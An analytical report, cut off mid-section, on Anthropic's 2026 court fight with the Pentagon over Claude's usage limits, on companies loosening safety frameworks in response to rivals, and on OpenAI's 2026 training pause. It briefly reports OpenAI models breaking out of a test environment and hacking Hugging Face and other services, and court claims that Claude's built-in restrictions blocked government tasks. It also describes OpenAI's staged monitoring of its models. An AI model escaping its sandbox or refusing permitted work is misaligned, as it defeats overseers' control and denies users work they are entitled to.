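Anthropic sold its Claude models to the military but restricted how the military could use them. Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

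The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had not treated these limits as a danger. While they were in place, it gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address".

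Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, later said that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to the limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. He described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policies.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the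 first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the Pentagon needed it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The government's retaliation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including activity unrelated to defense.

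Hegseth first relied on a 2010 law concerning adversaries who might sabotage military systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. According to the district court, it does not let the secretary bar that supplier from other agencies or from unrelated business with defense contractors.

The government's conduct made its fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing that "we are very close here." In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

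### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard days earlier.

OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract language it published allowed use "for all lawful purposes" and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI later added a clause against intentional surveillance of Americans.

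Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on weapons could prohibit the same things today, but OpenAI's limit depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can loosen. OpenAI replied that its protections were better in practice because it would run its own safety software and keep cleared staff involved. Anthropic's limits were only contractual, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or block a prohibited use. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater." He was criticizing a direct competitor that had just taken over some of Anthropic's business.

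Some employees of rival companies OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic's case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The court cases

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The case at the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a designation under a 2018 supply chain law.

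Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticizing them, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no reasonable basis for calling it a supply chain risk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that her final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

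The Washington court, by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defense work, according to the Associated Press report *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

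The judges disagreed most clearly about whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's use of Claude. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority also pointed to occasions when built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

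Both could be right, because Anthropic could build a restriction into the next model even if it couldn't alter the current one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, which would catch some hidden restrictions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But that worry applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than the others.

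The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018.

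A victory might not bring the business back. A Pentagon official said in September that 90 percent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had already moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). Officials expected to move the rest by October.

### Rivals and a customer that is also the state

A company that keeps a limit its rivals have dropped can lose a sale. Anthropic lost its Pentagon work this way, and Lin's ruling did not protect it from that loss. But the Pentagon also told thousands of other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic and threatened to force it to deliver, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

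In the repeated game described earlier, suppose that a government, unlike the court in the earlier example, punishes restraint by taking 1 point a round from every company that keeps a limit. Joint restraint is then worth 2 points a round instead of 3, and the weight each side must give the next round for restraint to last rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. A penalty of 2 points raises it to 1, so no realistic amount of patience would be enough.

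The two kinds of pressure also reinforce each other. Hegseth could threaten to drop Anthropic because other companies were willing to replace it. If every leading company had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, do without the best models, or force a company to supply one.

This makes it hard to say which pressure weakened the other companies' limits. Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened their rules before the 2026 dispute, when they could expect contracts but had not seen a company punished as Anthropic later was. In 2026 every supplier could see what had happened to Anthropic. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" after that may have wanted the business, feared the government or agreed with it.

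### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel began a war against Iran. That morning a missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, and most later accounts include more than 100 children among the dead. According to Just Security, the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

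American investigators preliminarily concluded that the United States was responsible for the strike and had relied on outdated targeting data, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). A later report on the investigation, summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, found that an intelligence analyst had noted changes at the site years before the strike. The attack's planners missed the note, partly because the military's systems did not share information. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

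The military was still using Claude during the phase-out. Palantir, a defense software company, had built it into the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google had left in 2018. Accounts of what Claude did there conflict:

- The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.
- Air Force Times reports that it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
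- A source close to Anthropic said in Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military used Claude extensively in Iran, but that it did not draw up target lists.

The evidence linking Claude to this strike is weaker. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the parts of Maven that used Claude. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Outdated records could have caused the strike without any AI, but nobody outside the military can rule out that Claude processed those records, ranked the target or helped justify the attack.

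In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike on a school in Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). Amnesty International USA quotes him as saying that the strike had not crossed Anthropic's limits in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude".

### What a human final decision protects

Amodei's answer is consistent with Anthropic's limit as written, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare. The military said that people made the final decisions. If a person approved the attack on the school, the strike was not autonomous, whatever Claude had contributed. Amodei could therefore say that nobody had broken the limit even if he did not know what Claude had done.

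Requiring a person to approve each attack doesn't limit how much of the earlier work a model does. A model could find the target, rank it, recommend a weapon and draft the legal case, leaving an officer only to approve the strike. The requirement also doesn't ensure that the officer has enough time or current information. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, because many officers worked at once and could have prepared some strikes in advance. It does show why human approval alone is little evidence of how carefully a person checked.

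Judging an attack by who approved it puts procedure ahead of results, as the later standard for precision bombing did. A stricter limit could require an officer to confirm a building's current use and record the date of the intelligence and the model's part in the decision. These rules would address what went wrong in Minab more directly. But Anthropic could not have enforced them without seeing how the Pentagon used Claude, and the Pentagon had already called a much smaller role for the company unacceptable.

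Human approval still has some value because it leaves a person whom a court or military inquiry can hold responsible, and it gives someone a chance to stop an attack based on a model's error. In Minab, however, human approval did not protect the children from an error in the data.

### The case for and against military work

Supporters of military work argue that other countries will use AI in war whether or not American companies take part, and that democracies need to be able to defend themselves. They also think an elected government should decide how to fight. Katsas's majority wrote that "in our Republic" the president and the secretary of war must balance the risks. A military that depends on a supplier's permission could lose a tool during an operation.

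Military AI might also spare civilians. Investigators found that the American military already had information suggesting the site in Minab had changed. A system that compared old target lists with newer notes and images might have caught the mistake. Anthropic accepted much of the argument for military AI, since it supplied the military for about two years and objected to only two uses.

Opponents answer that faster targeting can increase the number of attacks as well as improve them, and that officers may trust recommendations they have no time to check. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was narrower, because it rested on what Claude could reliably do. It would weaken as the models improved, unless Anthropic found another reason for the limit. His objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger, because better models could assemble more information about more people.

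The argument that elected governments should decide how they use AI is strongest where law and courts effectively limit what a government can do. It is weaker for secret uses that courts rarely see and for new uses that legislators have not considered. A company's refusal can check the government in those cases, but voters did not choose the company, and its rivals can undo the refusal by accepting the work.

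## AI safety frameworks become conditional on rivals, 2023 to July 2026

Limits on military use restrict a company's customers, but since 2023 AI companies have also promised to restrict themselves, by testing their models for dangerous capabilities and holding back any they could not make safe. A rival can undermine this kind of restraint too, by releasing a similar model without the same safeguards. By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added provisions for that possibility to their policies.

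### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models before release with help from outside experts, report what the models could and could not do, and guard the model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its owner's controls. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The commitments did not name a level of danger at which a company had to stop.

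Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Because the scores reflect only public information, outsiders cannot tell whether a zero means poor security or good security that a company keeps secret.

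At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, some of them new signatories, went further by promising to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

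*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company could have reached 52 percent by adopting the best practices already found in the other frameworks. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development. A framework can therefore provide for a halt, as most of those METR compared do, without making clear when one would happen.

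### How an if-then framework works

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, eight months before the Seoul summit. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed a chess program at level 1 and Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, at level 2, because Claude 2 showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was not yet reliable enough to add much risk.

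A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of someone causing a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would also reach level 3 if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic did not define level 4, but promised to specify the warning signs for it before training a level 3 model.

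The "if" in this framework was a test result, and the "then" was a set of safeguards:

1. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It would also test every three months.
2. If a model showed warning signs of level 3 and the level 3 protections against theft were ready, training could continue.
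3. If the protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the model really was close to level 3, training would not resume until the protections were in place.
5. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic would have experts try to get significant help with a catastrophe from it. It could release the model only if they failed.

Anthropic designed the warning tests to detect risk before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. Suppose a model first fails the test at 1 unit of effective compute and becomes dangerous at 6. In the worst case, the company tests the model just before it reaches 1, finds nothing and trains it to almost 4 before testing again. Its effective compute would still have to grow by half (6/4 = 1.5) before it became dangerous. This margin depends on the buffer really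 being sixfold, and a year later Anthropic dropped the figure because the science of testing was too immature to support it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government proposals for such policies, called the commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's framework.

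### From extreme emergencies to careless rivals

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic said it would measure a model's risk against a world without rival AI systems, so it could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that other companies' models were just as dangerous. The aim was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The one exception was an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially. Its example was a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself could help prevent it. Anthropic would consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible. An ordinary competitor that skipped some safety tests would not have met this condition.

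The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, had a much broader exception in a footnote. It applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

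The emergency no longer had to be imminent, and the other developer did not have to be a rogue state. Anthropic still judged a model's help with biological weapons against what people could find online in 2023, so a rival's model could not make a dangerous model count as safe, though it could now change how Anthropic handled the danger.

Anthropic did not list the new exception among the most notable changes in that version. It described the update as maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only the summary would have had no reason to think the commitment now depended on rivals.

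The reasoning in the footnote depends on how much the dangers from two models overlap. Suppose one unguarded model gives terrorists a 10 percent chance of carrying out a major attack in a given year. If a second model would help the same people in the same way, the chance stays near 10 percent and the second company adds little risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance rises to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). A terrorist seeking instructions may well be able to use either of two models trained on similar data. The dangers are less likely to overlap if the concern is that a model sabotages the company using it, because each company that deploys such a model adds a new place where this can happen.

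The argument also makes safeguards hard to restore. Once several companies have released unguarded models that are close substitutes, each can say that restoring its own safeguards would barely reduce the risk, even though together they could reduce it a great deal. This resembles the repeated game in which each side breaks the restraint because it expects the other to.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

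Anthropic kept the exception in two smaller updates in 2025, then rewrote the whole *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. The new version separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic promised to maintain its existing level 3 protections, but moved many of the stronger safeguards for future models into its recommendations for the industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

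Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations, and to try to match better safeguards in a third.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
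| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has catastrophic risk contained | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay as needed until it does |
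| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A company is under the most pressure to cut corners in such a race, and Anthropic wrote the new policy because it expected one to happen. The second promise has the same weakness as Roosevelt's phrase "all of their opponents", because one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from it.

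In 1939, the European governments began with restraint and could drop it after accusing an enemy of a breach. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins without the stronger safeguards and must adopt them only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. It admitted that it would often lack the information to know whether it was in a situation that required them, so uncertainty could delay their adoption. If every company waited for such evidence about the others, none would adopt the safeguards first, even if all were willing.

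Anthropic made this change because of what it expected its competitors to do, not in retaliation for something a rival had done. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which others raced ahead while a careful developer paused, "has not yet arisen".

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic did not mention that dispute when it announced the policy, and the company's limits on military use were in a separate document. The date alone is therefore weak evidence of a connection.

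### Four updates by July 2026

Readers noticed that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left unclear whether the company might still pause in situations its specific promises didn't cover. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that Anthropic would "strongly consider pausing" in those situations too, which the company called a clarification. The addition gives some indication of Anthropic's intentions, but the company could consider a pause, decide against it and still have kept its word.

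Version 3.2, also from April, strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, request external reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, kept the same three situations involving competitors but changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when the two promises to delay apply. One way to meet the April definition was for AI to double the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. From July, the rate also had to be double the fastest sustained progress Anthropic had seen without such help.

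Suppose, for example, that the fastest sustained progress without AI's help was a ninefold gain in effective compute each year. Other sources of progress have since slowed to a threefold gain, but AI's help brings the total back up to ninefold. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, because threefold gains take two years to multiply to ninefold. The April definition could have covered this case. The July definition would require two years of ninefold gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year.

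Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of a runaway acceleration, and that AI's help in this example might only keep progress steady. That is a reasonable aim for the definition, but the change also means that AI could be doing much of AI research before either promise to delay applied.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other companies had made their frameworks depend on rivals before Anthropic's rewrite. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection, so its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

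Meta published its framework the same month. It promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if Meta could not reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already makes the same attack possible. Fewer of Meta's models would then meet this threshold as other developers released more dangerous ones. Anthropic had ruled out this kind of comparison in 2023.

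OpenAI followed in April 2025, writing that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

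| Policy | What rivals can affect | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Whether it loosens its restrictions | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Whether it lowers its safeguards | A developer passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it adopts its framework's measures | Others adopt similar ones |
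| Meta, February 2025 | Which of its models count as too dangerous | The model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether it adjusts its requirements | A developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Whether it must adopt stronger safeguards or delay | It has a clear lead, or all its capable competitors have strong safeguards |

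OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the careless developer sets a minimum that Anthropic's 2024 footnote lacked, but that minimum drops if the other developer weakens its safeguards. A company that stays slightly safer than a rival with almost no safeguards may still release something very dangerous. If two companies had this clause, each could comply by staying slightly safer than the least careful developer, without ever responding to the other.

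Four companies adopted such clauses between October 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's footnote may have made the later clauses easier to defend, which would be consistent with incremental precedent. But all four companies faced the same competition, so they could also have reached similar conclusions separately.

### Anthropic's reasons

In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described its policy's successes as well as its problems. It said that the need to meet the level 3 standard had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it had put all the level 3 protections in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and that several governments had begun to require such frameworks by law.

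The thresholds had been less useful. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it was often unclear whether a model had done so. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

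Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped and shifted their attention to competitiveness and growth. Some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

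Williams and Freund describe a further reason in Anthropic's *RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it, which could mislead the public about the risk.

Anthropic had faced a decision of this kind two weeks before the rewrite. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) reported on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report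 on sabotage risks anyway, so there is no sign that it was trying to hide them. Version 3.0 then dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only a much higher one.

Of these reasons, only competition explains why Anthropic thought that keeping its promise to pause might do more harm than breaking it. Anthropic wrote the original policy for the case in which safeguards were not ready, and promised to stop until they were. If one company cannot achieve the necessary security alone, a pause becomes more likely and probably longer, but that is not by itself a reason to abandon the promise. Ambiguous tests are a reason to choose better thresholds or to be more cautious.

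That argument depends partly on how much a careful company achieves by staying at the frontier. If its research and example make the whole industry safer, a long pause could leave the world worse off. But a pause could help, even if nobody joined in, if the company mostly makes the race faster. The view that its presence makes the industry safer may be right, but Anthropic has a large commercial interest in it and is therefore poorly placed to settle the question alone.

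### Mixed and critical replies

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought it was better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it would not keep. If the company had kept the pause commitment and its exception for careless rivals, it would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot.

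They also welcomed two new kinds of documents. In a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for its safety work that it does not treat as firm commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it explains why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. The reports also cover some models used only inside the company. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

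Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and governments that the company considered the danger serious. Reporting that the risk was too high while defending the model's release would attract much less attention. They were less troubled than some other critics because they had doubted that Anthropic would pause and knew about the earlier exception. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 later made the idea of a company stopping less hypothetical.

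Williams and Freund pointed out that Anthropic would mostly be judging itself, since it sets the goals in the Roadmap, assesses its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report covered a highly capable model and was significantly redacted. They suggested some easy promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before it released models above a certain capability. They also thought a company that blames competition for its decision should be pushing harder for regulation.

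Other critics felt misled. Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company had encouraged that impression by printing the commitment in bold type in 2023 and calling it the policy's most notable feature, then putting the exception in a footnote in 2024. Careful readers could have known that the policy did not strictly require a pause, since some observers had complained about this before the rewrite. But a public promise restrains a company mainly because breaking it is embarrassing, and the embarrassment depends on what most people believe the company promised.

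In the July 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts graded seven companies. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+. But no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI at least as capable as humans, even though Anthropic's pause commitment was still in force. The index's publisher, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, is not neutral about pausing, since it organized a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

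### Safeguards lowered and promises withdrawn

A company can weaken its framework by removing existing protections or by withdrawing promises about future models. Anthropic mostly withdrew promises. Williams and Freund found that version 3.0 of its framework did not lower any existing safeguards. However, the company had loosened some requirements earlier.

| Date | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
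| October 2024 | Regular tests every six months instead of three | Existing procedure loosened |
| March 2025 | No longer promises to define the next level's tests in advance | Future promise withdrawn |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | Requirement lowered just before it applied |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Future promise withdrawn |
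| February 2026 | Protection against theft by powerful governments becomes a recommendation | Future promise withdrawn |
| July 2026 | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | Existing transparency reduced |

The May 2025 change comes closest to lowering a safeguard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* no longer required level 3 security to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic activated the level 3 protections that month. It argued that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them. This may be right, but changing a standard just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that the company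 could not have met the old one. The published policies do not show whether Anthropic's actual security became weaker.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It had also not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of its compliance. The new version of the policy therefore doubled the interval between regular tests and dropped the fixed buffer.

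This looks like incremental precedent, since Anthropic changed the rules to fit what it had been doing. The changes could also have an innocent explanation, because the company was the first to try such a policy and some of its original rules were guesses. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to rush their tests. The direction of the changes can help distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic made some rules stricter, for instance by adding thresholds in 2024 and 2025 and by giving the Trust more power over outside reviews in 2026, but those changes mostly concerned what the company must examine and report. Its promises about when it must stop became weaker with each major version.

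## A training pause and new voluntary accords, August to December 2026

Less than six months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, OpenAI halted part of its training. The halt followed two separate events in the summer of 2026, a break-in by OpenAI's own models and tests suggesting that its next model was unusually good at hacking.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra tests

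In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The test measured how well the models could turn security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later joined to assess the models' behavior.

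OpenAI's next model, Astra, had no part in the incident. But on 7 August OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Earlier models had reached only the level below, High. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

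- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Much of what OpenAI halted was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

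| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case |
| Between the incident and 18 August | Halted reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks |
| 7 August | Said that Astra might be Critical, and paused work on it that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week halt and said its largest planned run was still on hold |
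| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The pause was partial, since smaller training runs and tests continued. But Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that no leading company had publicly slowed a model over its hacking abilities before.

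### What the pause cost

OpenAI described the new safeguards on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had begun isolating research tasks from the internet and from each other, and said this had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A significant number of tasks involving Astra were still waiting to move to the safer systems.

The company also extended its monitoring. Before the incident it had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not watched every run in which a model used tools. The new system works in stages:

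1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a word or piece of a word.
2. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning it has written down.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. Otherwise OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

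OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers. With a fixed supply of chips, monitoring therefore cuts the amount of that activity a company can run by about a sixth (20/120), and a rival that skipped monitoring could run a fifth more than the company. The extra computing varies between tasks, and much of a company's computing doesn't need this kind of monitoring. Unlike a two-week halt, the reduction lasts as long as the company keeps the safeguard.

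### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

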